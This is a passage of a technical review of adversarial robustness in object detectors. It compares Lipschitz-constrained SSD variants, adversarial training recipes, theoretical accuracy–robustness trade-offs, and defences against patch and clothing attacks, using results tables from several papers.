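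Lébé and colleagues applied this idea to SSD in July 2026. The constant of a convolutional layer is its largest singular value, the greatest factor by which it can stretch an input. Dividing the weights by that value reduces the constant to 1, but the layer's other singular values may then be much smaller, so gradients shrink from layer to layer and training suffers. If each of ten layers shrinks a gradient to 0.6 times its length, only 0.6 per cent of the original length remains. LipSSD therefore pushes all the singular values towards 1 after the division by repeatedly replacing each value s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, which takes 0.6 to 0.79, then 0.94, then 0.99.

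LipSSD also replaces the usual activation function, which sets negative features to zero, with one that sorts small groups of features and so preserves the length of gradients. Most pooling layers take the square root of a sum of squares instead of the maximum, but one of the original pooling layers remains, with a constant of 3. Lébé and colleagues left the box head unconstrained because it is unclear how well constrained networks can predict coordinates. They offer no proof that any particular detection will survive an attack, and present LipSSD as a way to improve measured robustness.

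The second version tested, SLipSSD, multiplies the output of each convolutional layer by a factor that depends on the layer's size. This raises the network's Lipschitz constant and makes the network easier to train accurately.

Another setting, the temperature τ, controls the balance between accuracy and robustness. A constrained network cannot produce large gaps between class scores for similar images, so the training loss multiplies the scores by τ before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and a gap of 0.8, the leading class has a probability of 0.69 at τ = 1 and 0.9997 at τ = 10. At τ = 10 the loss is already close to zero, so training does little to widen the gap. At τ = 1 training keeps widening it, which makes the detector harder to attack but less accurate on difficult images. Lowering τ also made SLipSSD more resistant to attacks on the localisation loss, even though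 τ affects only the classification loss.

### What the constraint costs

On PASCAL VOC, the constraint lowers mAP on clean images considerably. The table shows mAP on clean images and under six white-box attacks with a total budget of 3. The last three attacks come from *TOG*. None of the detectors was trained on attacked images.

| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
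| Classification loss | 1.8 | 7.4 | 16.6 |
| Localisation loss | 2.6 | 16.4 | 33.2 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 7.0 | 25.7 |
| Fabrication | 1.9 | 24.1 | 41.4 |
| Vanishing | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| Mislabelling | 1.2 | 40.0 | 52.0 |

SLipSSD loses 13.6 points on clean images and LipSSD loses 22.1. Both are more robust than SSD under every attack, by a margin that ranges from 16.6 to 52.0 for LipSSD. Some of the clean loss may occur because the constraint rules out starting from a backbone with ordinary pre-trained weights, which Lébé and colleagues acknowledge may hurt clean accuracy.

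The drop in performance on clean images almost disappears on two narrower datasets, KITTI and LARD. KITTI consists of road scenes with three classes (cars, cyclists and pedestrians), and LARD consists of flight simulator images in which the detector has to find runways.

| Dataset | Test | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Clean | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| KITTI | Classification attack | 22.9 | 53.8 | 65.3 |
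| LARD | Clean | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| LARD | Classification attack | 2.6 | 17.2 | 22.4 |

These attacks were mild. With a budget of 1 and images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a perturbation spread evenly over the image would change each pixel value by about a seventh of one level on the 0–255 scale. At a budget of 3 on KITTI, LipSSD still scored 48.9 under the localisation attack, compared with 7.0 for SSD. The small loss of clean accuracy also depends on the detector. When Lébé and colleagues constrained FCOS in the same way, clean accuracy fell from 78.7 to 74.7 on KITTI and from 96.5 to 88.8 on LARD.

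Training a LipSSD takes about twice as long as training a standard SSD. Detection is no slower, because the finished weights fit into ordinary convolutional layers. Lébé and colleagues did not apply the approach to transformer detectors such as DETR, because nobody has found a satisfactory way to constrain their attention layers. They also found parts of recent YOLO models harder to control.

### Constraint and adversarial training together

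The same paper compares the constraint with MTD and combines the two. Lébé and colleagues generated the training attacks from the classification and localisation losses, so the other four attacks in the next table were not part of MTD training. The test budget is 5.

| Attack | SSD with MTD | SLipSSD | SLipSSD with MTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | 65.1 | 61.2 |
| Classification loss | 16.8 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
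| Localisation loss | 33.3 | 7.2 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 15.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication | 32.6 | 8.3 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing | 33.1 | 7.3 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling | 38.4 | 13.6 | 53.7 |

The models in the first two columns have nearly the same clean accuracy, so their robustness can be compared fairly. Adversarial training gives far more robustness, even against the unseen attacks. On this dataset, a constraint therefore does not match the robustness of adversarial training with a smaller loss of clean accuracy, at least at the setting that SLipSSD uses.

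Combining the two lowers performance on clean images by another 2.9 points. The combined detector is slightly weaker against the two attacks used in training but 1.6 to 15.3 points stronger against all four unseen ones. The largest gain is against mislabelling, perhaps because the constraint covers the classification head and not the box head. All the unseen attacks still perturb the whole image, so these results do not cover patch attacks.

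### How much of the drop comes from the recipe

Lébé and colleagues also trained an SSD with MTD, closely following the original procedure. That detector scored 46.6 on clean images, 17.5 points lower than the version in the table above. Both versions used the same attack algorithm, so the difference must come from other parts of the training.

They highlight a difference in batch normalisation, which rescales the features in each layer using a mean and variance estimated from the training images. The original MTD detector used it and the better one did not. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021) argue in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* that clean and attacked images have different feature statistics, which could explain the harm. MTD updates the weights only on attacked images, so its estimates describe those images and may fit clean ones badly.

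The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, probably differed as well. Zhang and Wang used stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Lébé and colleagues say they followed the original procedure for the version with batch normalisation, but also that they used Adam "instead of SGD for both models" when comparing SSD with SLipSSD. The wording is ambiguous, but the most natural reading is that 46.6 came from SGD with batch normalisation and 64.1 from Adam without it. If so, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the optimiser from that of batch normalisation.

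Changing the optimiser alone can have a large effect. When Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN from a robust backbone at the full learning rate, it scored 64.7 on clean images with SGD and 54.2 with AdamW. When they lowered the backbone's learning rate to a tenth, AdamW scored higher, with 69.7 against 67.9 for SGD.

The comparison between 77.5 and 48.0 is also flawed because the two numbers come from different training recipes. Dong and colleagues trained their standard SSD without batch normalisation but took MTD's score from Zhang and Wang, who had trained from scratch with batch normalisation. Zhang and Wang's own undefended SSD scored 72.1, so 5.4 points of the 29.5-point gap are the difference between the two undefended detectors. The table lists the available measurements of MTD on SSD.

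| Measured by | Recipe for the robust detector | Undefended | With MTD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wang | From scratch, SGD, batch normalisation | 72.1 | 48.0 | 24.1 |
| Li and colleagues | Starts from a detector trained on clean images | 76.2 | 55.3 | 20.9 |
| Li and colleagues | Starts from a robust backbone, AdamW | 76.2 | 58.3 | 17.9 |
| Lébé and colleagues | Close to the original, batch normalisation | 78.7 | 46.6 | 32.1 |
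| Lébé and colleagues | Adam, no batch normalisation | 78.7 | 64.1 | 14.6 |

The rows from Li and colleagues are a better guide to the original setting than the last two rows, because they keep the budget at 8 levels per value. Their loss is 18 to 21 points, which suggests that roughly a third of the original drop is due to the recipe and the choice of baseline, and that the rest remains even with the better training. In the last two rows, more than half of the loss appears to come from the recipe, but the training attacks were much weaker. Lébé and colleagues used a total budget of 1, which on a 300 by 300 image amounts to about half a level per value if the attack spreads it evenly. Moving every value by 8 levels would take a total budget of about 16.

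For Faster R-CNN the training recipe matters more. Li and colleagues trained it on the summed loss in eleven ways, and clean accuracy ranged from 44.6 to 70.1, against 80.4 without a defence. The worst recipe began with an ordinary ImageNet backbone and used SGD. Starting instead from a detector already trained on clean images raised clean accuracy to 58.5 and the score under attack from 15.7 to 19.0. Using the robust backbone with a low learning rate gave 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under attack. Both scores rose each time, so the first two recipes were not at the limit of any trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

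A substantial gap persists on MS-COCO, even with a budget of 4 and the best recipe. These are AP50 scores on clean images, averaged over classes, for detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Detector | Undefended | Robust training, ordinary backbone | Robust training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 | 41.2 | 49.3 |
| FCOS | 60.9 | 35.6 | 46.6 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 | 44.8 | 49.1 |

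The robust backbone recovered between a quarter and almost half of the loss, but still left the detectors 13 to 14 points down. With the more modern ConvNeXt-T backbone, the robust detectors scored between 52.0 and 55.4. Part of that gain may come from ConvNeXt-T being a better network, which would also help an undefended detector.

### The argument that the trade-off is inherent

Better recipes might eventually close the gap, unless accuracy and robustness are incompatible in principle. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and lists explanations based on the features that a model learns. The best-known of these arguments is a theorem about classifiers by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Its premises describe an artificial dataset with two classes, +1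 and −1:

1. One feature is robust but imperfect. It equals the correct label 95 per cent of the time and the wrong one otherwise, and a small perturbation cannot change its sign.
2. Many other features are almost useless individually but excellent together. Each is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the side of the correct label.
3. The attacker can move every feature by twice that small mean.

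Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with a mean of 0.03 for class +1. Their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is positive, and therefore correct, in 99.9 per cent of cases. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.06 shifts the average to about −0.03, which makes it wrong in 99.9 per cent of cases. The same change barely affects the robust feature, whose value is +1 or −1.

No classifier can avoid this, however it combines the features. Suppose one is right on 99 per cent of clean examples. The robust feature is misleading in 5 per cent of examples, and the classifier can be wrong on at most one fifth of those, because that already makes up its 1 per cent of errors. On the rest it must follow the weak features. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose robust feature is correct, the result looks exactly like a clean example of the other class with a misleading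 robust feature. The classifier assigns such examples to the other class at least four times in five, which is wrong here. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19 per cent.

In general, if the robust feature is correct with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ · p/(1 − p), where δ is now an error rate. With p = 0.95, a classifier with 96 per cent clean accuracy can be at most 76 per cent accurate under attack, while one that uses only the robust feature is 95 per cent accurate with or without an attack. More data or a better algorithm would not raise this limit, because it is a property of the dataset.

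Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a different decomposition. A classifier fails under attack either because it is already wrong on the clean image, or because it is right but the image lies within the budget of its decision boundary. Hence

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

This identity does not imply a trade-off, since both terms could be zero, so they give an example of one. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips as wide as the attack budget and label the strips alternately negative and positive. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within reach of a boundary, so its robust error is 100 per cent. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and its robust error of 50 per cent is the lowest possible. The trade-off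 in this example depends on points with different labels lying closer together than the attacker can move them.

Their training method, TRADES, turns the decomposition into a loss. One term penalises errors on clean images, and the other penalises differences between the predictions for a clean image and its attacked version. The user chooses the weight of the second term, which controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness, much as the temperature does in LipSSD.

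### Whether real images meet the premises

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked the premise about distance on four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual attack budget is 0.031, so the two images would remain far apart even if an attacker changed both. The other datasets gave similar results, except for a few duplicates and very noisy images in two of them.

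When classes are this far apart, a classifier can be both accurate and robust by assigning each image to the class with the nearest member. An attacked CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its original and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from any image of another class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. This classifier can't be used in practice, because it would have to know every image that can belong to each class. The measurements also cover only the images in the datasets.

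This does not contradict the earlier theorem, because the classes overlap in the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues but apparently not in CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues also make a weaker claim that does not require overlapping classes. They suggest that ordinary networks may owe part of their accuracy to fragile features even where a better classifier exists, and that robust training then removes those features. Yang and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss to current training methods. They found that robust classifiers did much better on training images than on test images, and that dropout, a standard technique against overfitting, narrowed this gap.

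The case is less clear for detectors. Yang and colleagues compared whole images with one label each, but a detector must also distinguish a faint object of a few pixels from plain background. The difference between the two may well be smaller than the change an attacker is allowed to make. This would fit the poor results on small objects under attack, but it is only a conjecture.

### Detectors that lost little or nothing

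Chen, Xie and colleagues used attacked images to improve clean accuracy. Their method, Det-AdvProp, chooses between a classification attack and a localisation attack, as MTD does, but also trains on the clean image. It keeps separate batch normalisation statistics for clean and attacked images, and discards those for attacked images after training. On MS-COCO, it raised the clean mAP of six EfficientDet detectors by 0.3 to 0.8 points, averaged over strict overlap thresholds, and by up to 1.1 when combined with another form of data augmentation. Training took about three times as long. Tripling the amount of ordinary training raised mAP by 0.1 and 0.2 points for the two detectors they tested, compared with 0.3 and 0.8 for Det-AdvProp.

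The attacks had a budget of only 1 to 3 levels instead of 8. At a budget of 1, MTD-style training without the separate statistics lowered the clean mAP of the same two detectors by 2.2 and 1.5 points, so the separation matters. But Chen, Xie and colleagues measured robustness to noise, blur, weather and a change of dataset, not to strong white-box attacks. Since the finished detector uses only the statistics for clean images, its accuracy under such attacks could be low. Det-AdvProp shows that training on attacked images need not harm clean accuracy, but it doesn't show that a robust detector can be accurate on clean images.

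The gains were largest where data was scarce. In single-class detectors, Det-AdvProp added 3.3 points for doughnuts, which had 1,585 training images, and 0.3 points for people, which had 66,808. Tsipras and colleagues observed the same pattern in classifiers. Adversarial training acted as data augmentation and could raise clean accuracy when training examples were few, but it lowered clean accuracy when there were more.

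Feature alignment keeps more of the robustness but lowers accuracy on clean images. Xu, Huang and Pan (2020), in *Using Feature Alignment Can Improve Clean Average Precision and Adversarial Robustness*, trained a detector on clean and attacked images with equal weight. They added a penalty that pulls the backbone's features for an attacked image towards both its features for the clean version and those of a second detector trained only on clean images. On MS-COCO, a standard YOLOv3 scored 54.5 on clean images and 6.5 on average under attacks of one to ten steps. Plain adversarial training scored 49.0 and 8.9, and feature alignment 51.0 and 12.0. Feature alignment was better on both measures than the other robust detectors, but it was still 3.5 points below the standard one on clean images, and its score under attack was still low.

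They used a training budget of about 2.5 levels for that test. In experiments on PASCAL VOC, they also increased the number of attack steps at a fixed step size, and clean accuracy fell again. With feature alignment, YOLOv3 scored 74.5 after training on one-step attacks and 67.7 after training on three-step attacks. With plain adversarial training, it fell further, from 72.4 to 60.4. Faster R-CNN with alignment hardly changed, going from 83.4 to 82.5, so the loss of clean accuracy from a stronger training attack also varies between detectors.

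The KITTI result is the best evidence that robustness does not reduce clean accuracy by a fixed amount. SLipSSD matched the standard SSD on clean images and more than doubled its score under the classification attack, although only at a small attack budget. One possible reason is that the bound in the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues forces a trade-off only when robust features leave some labels undetermined, and the outline of a car or a runway may determine nearly all of them. Distinguishing the twenty everyday classes in PASCAL VOC probably requires finer detail, which an attacker can change more easily. Lébé and colleagues also suspect that robustness is harder to achieve on PASCAL VOC, but suggest that larger models or a constrained backbone with ImageNet pre-training might recover the lost accuracy.

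## Whether training on one attack protects against another

The developer chooses the attack used in training, but the attacker chooses the one that the detector has to withstand. If robustness extended only to the training attack, anyone could get round it by using a different one. A short argument gives reason to worry about this:

1. Adversarial training lowers the loss only on the altered images that it samples, which are the ones that the training attack finds.
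2. A new attack may find altered images that training did not sample.
3. Training therefore need not have lowered the loss on those images, so the protection need not carry over.

The conclusion is limited because the first premise describes what training optimises, not everything the network learns. A detector can handle most test photographs without having trained on them, because what it learns from one image often holds for similar ones. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how far protection carries over to other attacks.

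A network that withstands every change one attack permits also withstands any attack limited to a subset of those changes. For example, a network that withstands every change within a budget of 50 also withstands every change within a budget of 10, but the reverse does not follow. Patches and whole-image perturbations each permit changes that the other does not, so even perfect robustness to one would not guarantee robustness to the other. A patch can turn a pixel from 120 to 255, a shift of 135 levels, or about 17 times a budget of 8. A whole-image perturbation can change pixels that the patch never touches.

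In some of the experiments described above, protection carried over to attacks not used in training. Detectors trained with MTD resisted DAG and RAP, and SLipSSD with MTD did better than MTD alone against four unseen attacks. But all those attacks perturb the whole image, so they search much the same set of possible perturbations, with different objectives.

### Training on one whole-image attack and testing on eight

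Winter and colleagues ran a broader test with four whole-image attacks. EBAD and CAA mainly change labels, and CAA does so by exploiting which objects usually appear together. OSFD distorts the detector's internal features, which can make objects vanish, appear or change class. PhantomSponges adds phantom boxes using a universal perturbation, meaning the same one is applied to every image.

They took a YOLOv3 and a Faster R-CNN trained on MS-COCO and fine-tuned copies of each on attacked PASCAL VOC images. They prepared these images before training, whereas the methods described earlier run the attack inside the training loop. They tested every copy on eight sets of attacked images, with some attacks included at several strengths. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP on clean images and on five of the eight sets. The number after CAA or EBAD is the attack's strength in pixel levels.

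| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA-30 | EBAD-10 | EBAD-50 | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 22.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 48.7 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA-30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD-10 | 75.4 | 38.1 | 70.1 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 66.2 |
| EBAD-50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 70.0 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 73.6 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
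| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 67.6 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD-50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on any one of the attacks raised the score against all the others, but by different amounts. The detector trained on EBAD-50 scored 66.0 against EBAD-50 and 49.4 against OSFD, while the one trained on OSFD scored 69.1 against OSFD and 53.5 against EBAD-50. Protection carried over better between the two label attacks, EBAD-50 and CAA-30. The detector trained on EBAD-50 scored 66.8 against CAA-30, slightly more than the one trained on CAA-30. The detector trained on CAA-30 scored 60.6 against EBAD-50, 5.4 points less than the one trained on EBAD-50.

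Winter and colleagues conclude that robustness does not transfer well from weaker attacks to stronger ones. The results for the two strengths of EBAD fit this conclusion and are what one would expect from the sets. Training on EBAD-50 protected against EBAD-10 as well as training on EBAD-10 did, but training on EBAD-10 gave a score of only 39.3 against EBAD-50. Strength can't explain the whole pattern, though, because training on either OSFD or EBAD-50 fails to protect adequately against the other.

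The attacks' aims explain more of the difference in protection. Under OSFD, the detector trained on EBAD-50 scored 57.5 for positions and 66.4 for labels, compared with 73.8 and 78.1 for the detector trained on OSFD. The gap was larger for positions, which EBAD mostly leaves unchanged. Under EBAD-50, the gap was larger for labels. The detector trained on OSFD scored 62.7 for labels and 66.6 for positions, compared with 73.9 and 72.8 for the detector trained on EBAD-50.

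The gaps were wider with Faster R-CNN. The detector trained on EBAD-50 scored 64.5 against EBAD-50 but only 33.7 against OSFD images computed on Faster R-CNN. The detector trained on PhantomSponges scored 7.9 against the same OSFD images, little better than the original detector's 3.4.

Training on a mixture of attacks closed most of the gap. When three quarters of the training images were attacked with OSFD and the rest with EBAD-50, YOLOv3 scored 68.9 against OSFD and 64.8 against EBAD-50, within 1.2 points of the detectors trained on each attack alone. It also did better against CAA-30 than the detector trained on CAA-30. But CAA has a similar aim to EBAD, so this result is only weak evidence of protection against attacks unlike both OSFD and EBAD. Against PhantomSponges, the detector trained on the mixture scored 67.4, compared with 73.0 for the one trained on PhantomSponges.

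Training on a single attack lowered YOLOv3's clean mAP from 75.8 to between 68.7 and 75.4. EBAD-50, which visibly distorts images, caused the largest drop. Adding clean images to the training set recovered some clean mAP but reduced robustness by much more. With CAA-30 applied to only a quarter of the images, clean mAP rose from 72.2 to 74.2, but the score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

### Old attack images and a retrained detector

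All these scores depend on whether Winter and colleagues recomputed the attacked test images after retraining the detectors. They report using "the same set of attacks" as in their tests of the original detectors, and they do not mention recomputing the images. They seem not to have done so. A fresh white-box attack should not make a detector more accurate, but the OSFD detector scored 73.9 on CAA-10 images and 73.5 on clean ones, and the EBAD-50 detector scored 70.0 on EBAD-10 images and 68.7 on clean ones.

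The result for clean fine-tuning supports the same conclusion. With no attacked images in training, the score under EBAD-10 rose from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the detector having adapted to the kind of photographs used in the test. That may be part of the reason, but attack images optimised for one set of weights can also become less harmful because the weights have changed.

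If the test images were old, the high scores in the table are only upper bounds on robustness, for the mixture as well as the specialists. The low scores are still evidence of weakness, since an attacker who can compute new images can also reuse the old ones. The size of the gaps could change, because new images might also lower a detector's score on the attack it was trained on.

An early defence against patches shows how much recomputation can matter. In *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse trained a detector alongside a second network that generates patches. The generator learns to draw patches that make the detector report an object that isn't there, and the detector learns to ignore them. The two networks are trained alternately, so the patches keep changing as the detector improves.

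They tested the result with two kinds of patch that the generator had not made. One came from optimising the pixels directly. The other came from a method that favours natural-looking textures. These are the mAP scores for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone:

| Test patches | Undefended | Defended, old patches | Defended, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly optimised | 3.9 | 33.1 | 5.6 |
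| Natural-looking texture | 4.8 | 9.7 | 5.1 |

"Old" patches were computed on the undefended detector, and "new" ones on the defended detector. A patch of random noise, which only covers part of the image, left the defended detector at 36.4. The defence therefore looks almost complete against old patches that were directly optimised. Changing the texture removes most of the benefit, and recomputing the patches removes nearly all of it.

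Some larger networks stayed more accurate against new patches. A Mask R-CNN, which extends Faster R-CNN to outline each object, scored 14.9 and 17.6 against the two kinds of new patch when it had a larger backbone. Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 41.8 to 41.4 for the Faster R-CNN in the table. Gittings and colleagues suspect that the generator did not produce enough different patches. That would fit the first premise of the argument, because training would have helped with the patches it sampled but not with those it missed.

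### Sampling more patches

Sampling patches well is expensive. An attacker usually wants a universal patch, one pattern that works on many images, and finding it takes many optimisation steps, which the developer would have to repeat after every weight update. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, reduced the cost by keeping a library of partly optimised patches. At each training step, their method takes a patch Ξ from the library, improves it for a few steps on the current images to get a stronger patch ξ, and trains the network on ξ. It then moves the stored patch part of the way towards the stronger one:

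Ξ ← (1 − σ)Ξ + σξ.

If a pixel is 100 in the stored patch and 140 in the improved patch, and σ is 0.25, the library keeps 110. The next search from this patch therefore starts closer to the improved version. Each patch has its own target class and step size, so that the library does not fill up with near copies.

Tests on a classifier of small images show that, without this variety, a model can resist one attack and still be vulnerable to a similar one. An earlier method, which updated a single patch one step at a time, kept 41 per cent accuracy against patches optimised from random noise, but only 9 per cent when the attacker started from a piece of a real photograph. The two attacks had the same set Δ and the same aim, and differed only in their starting point. The library method kept 56 per cent accuracy against the first attack and 55 per cent against the second. When Metzen and colleagues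 initially filled the library with random noise instead of pieces of photographs, accuracy against the second attack dropped to 32 per cent.

They also trained a detector, a YOLOv3 that finds traffic lights. Its mAP on clean images was 41 with or without the defence. Under attack it was 9 after ordinary training, 26 with the earlier single-patch method, and 35 to 38 with a library of ten patches. This is much better than the result of Gittings and colleagues, but the task was in some ways easier, because the patches covered only 0.45 per cent of the image and did not overlap the object.

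In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating adversarial training can supply the missing variety of attacks. They optimised patches against YOLOv10, trained the detector on them, optimised new patches against the hardened detector, and continued for five rounds. They scored only the class "person", by average precision over strict overlap thresholds. The detector scored 58 to 59 on clean images throughout. Plain grey squares lowered this to between 52 and 54 by covering part of each person.

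When each round used a single new patch and discarded the old ones, patches lowered accuracy by another 10 points on average over all pairings of detectors and patches. With three new patches per round, each detector became more robust to its own round's patches, but the next round's detector lost some of that robustness. Keeping every earlier patch in the training set prevented this loss. Even then, new patches optimised against the latest detector lowered accuracy, and it recovered only part of the way to the level with grey squares.

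Bayer and colleagues see this as a failure to generalise across attacks, although every patch came from the same method. The failure may come partly from patch size, since the training patches measured 75 to 90 per cent of the shorter side of a person's box and the test patches only 50 per cent. The experiment also used few patches, because each took about three and a half hours to optimise, so it does not show that training on a larger and more varied set would fail.

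### From faint perturbations to patches and clothing

Whole-image training samples no patches at all, yet it sometimes protects against them. Li and colleagues measured this in *PBCAT* with three attacks that hide people. AdvPatch is a square, printable patch placed on each person. AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that covers clothing, and AdvCaT is a clothing texture that looks like camouflage. They optimised each attack against the trained detector itself, so these scores do not have the weakness of old images. The figures are AP50 for people:

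| Detector | Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Clean images | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | Whole-image attacks | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| FCOS | Clean images | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | Whole-image attacks | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| DN-DETR | Clean images | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | Whole-image attacks | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Training Faster R-CNN on whole-image attacks also protected it against all three of the other attacks. This is evidence against a strong version of the argument that training protects only against similar attacks, since the whole-image attacks changed each pixel by only a few levels, far less than a printed pattern does. The same training helped DN-DETR against patches but not against clothing. It helped FCOS against clothing but lowered its score under AdvPatch by 24 points.

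Li and colleagues do not explain that fall. The training may have made FCOS rely on features that a patch can more easily imitate or hide. Alternatively, the search may have failed to find a strong patch for the undefended FCOS, whose score of 53.9 is high compared with 37.3 and 2.4 for the other two detectors. In that case, the original FCOS was less robust than it looked. Under either explanation, defenders cannot assume that whole-image training is harmless where patches are the main threat.

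The method of whole-image training matters too. The detectors in the table started from a robust backbone. A Faster R-CNN trained with MTD from an ordinary backbone scored almost as well under AdvPatch (54.6) but only 1.4 under AdvTexture.

*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares how a single Faster R-CNN trained on whole-image attacks performed under different kinds of attack. It scored 96.0 on clean images, and 93.3 and 94.4 under NumbOD and LGP, two whole-image attacks not used in its training. It scored 55.5 under AdvPatch and 9.6 under AdvTshirt, a larger patch on a T-shirt that deforms. FCOS scored 30.5 and 7.2 under the same two patch attacks. The Faster R-CNN's protection held against new ways of computing a faint perturbation but broke down as the altered area became large and conspicuous.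 These results agree with the figures above but don't independently confirm them, because some of the same researchers worked on both papers and used the same released detectors.

### PBCAT: patches and a faint perturbation together

PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training) trains on both kinds of change at once. For Faster R-CNN, it builds each training image as follows:

1. **Place a patch.** Each labelled object has a 50 per cent chance of receiving a square patch, at a random position near the centre of its box. The patch's side is 0.28 times the diagonal of the box, so a box of 60 by 80 pixels gets a patch of 28 by 28. A fixed position would let the detector work out the box from the patch.
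2. **Select the sensitive parts.** The method divides the square into 64 sub-patches and computes the average size of the loss gradient in each. It keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, where a change to the pixels affects the loss most.
3. **Perturb.** Pixels in the selected parts may move by up to 64 levels. A faint perturbation of up to 4 levels covers the whole image.
4. **Train.** The detector learns from the result with the correct boxes and labels. As in "free" training, one backward pass serves both the weights and the perturbation.

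The total change is δ = Apply(δ_p ⊙ M, x) + δ_g, where δ_p is the patch, M is a mask that equals 1 in the selected parts and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplies the two pixel by pixel, Apply places the result on the image, and δ_g is the faint perturbation. Choosing the parts by gradient saves much computation, because PBCAT gets all the gradients it needs from the same pass. Earlier patch training for classifiers tried many positions for each patch, and the computation this takes would grow with the number of objects in the image.

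Li and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed to Faster R-CNN's AP50:

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected parts and faint perturbation (PBCAT) | 77.6 | 60.2 or 63.3 | 56.4 |

The paper reports the full method's value under AdvTexture as 60.2 in the introduction and main comparison, but as 63.3 in the table showing the effect of removing parts of the method. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference in the version published at ICCV 2025. Their claimed improvement of 29.7 points over whole-image training matches the lower value, though the conclusion is the same with either.

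Training on square patches alone did not protect against AdvPatch, even though AdvPatch is also a square patch. The training patches could change a pixel by at most 64 levels, whereas AdvPatch has no such limit, so it lay outside the training set Δ. Adding the faint perturbation to the training doubled the score. That fits the earlier finding that whole-image training helps this detector against patches, but it does not explain why.

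Adding patches didn't always help, however. Training with square patches and the faint perturbation gave lower scores under both clothing attacks than whole-image training had, at 24.9 and 19.5 against 30.5 and 39.6. The improvement came from using selected parts of the patch, and for AdvTexture those parts had to be selected by gradient, since a random half of the sub-patches gave 14.2. In a version with 16 sub-patches, doubling the side of the square lowered the score from 50.8 to 24.6 under AdvTexture and from 78.3 to 63.4 under AdvPatch. Li and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from what remains. If so, a developer can't answer the argument simply by sampling from a bigger set.

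The protection against clothing is the best example here of robustness extending to an attack absent from training, but it depends heavily on the settings. Keeping 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the sub-patches gave scores of 43.7, 60.2 and 19.0 respectively under AdvTexture. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same three attacks used for the main results, and the setting they adopted did best. The clothing attacks therefore probably influenced the tuning, even though they were absent from the training images, and a texture not used in tuning might do more damage.

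PBCAT also raised the scores under two further patch attacks, from 31.7 to 90.9 for T-SEA and from 54.4 to 86.3 for a naturalistic patch. Li and colleagues computed those patches on the undefended detector, so this is the weaker kind of test. In videos of people wearing the two kinds of adversarial clothing, the detector trained with PBCAT found the wearers in most frames.

PBCAT's results were less consistent on other detectors. With a smaller patch budget of 32 levels, FCOS scored 58.0 under AdvPatch, 55.1 under AdvTexture and 26.0 under AdvCaT. PBCAT reversed the harm that whole-image training had done to FCOS under AdvPatch, but the score was only 4 points above that of the undefended detector. DN-DETR scored 56.3, 16.8 and 56.8 under the same three attacks. Among the clothing attacks, FCOS was weaker against AdvCaT and DN-DETR against AdvTexture, so success against one texture on one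 detector does not reliably predict success on another detector. For small patches on all 80 classes of MS-COCO, PBCAT improved on whole-image training by only about a point on FCOS and DN-DETR, compared with 7 points on Faster R-CNN.

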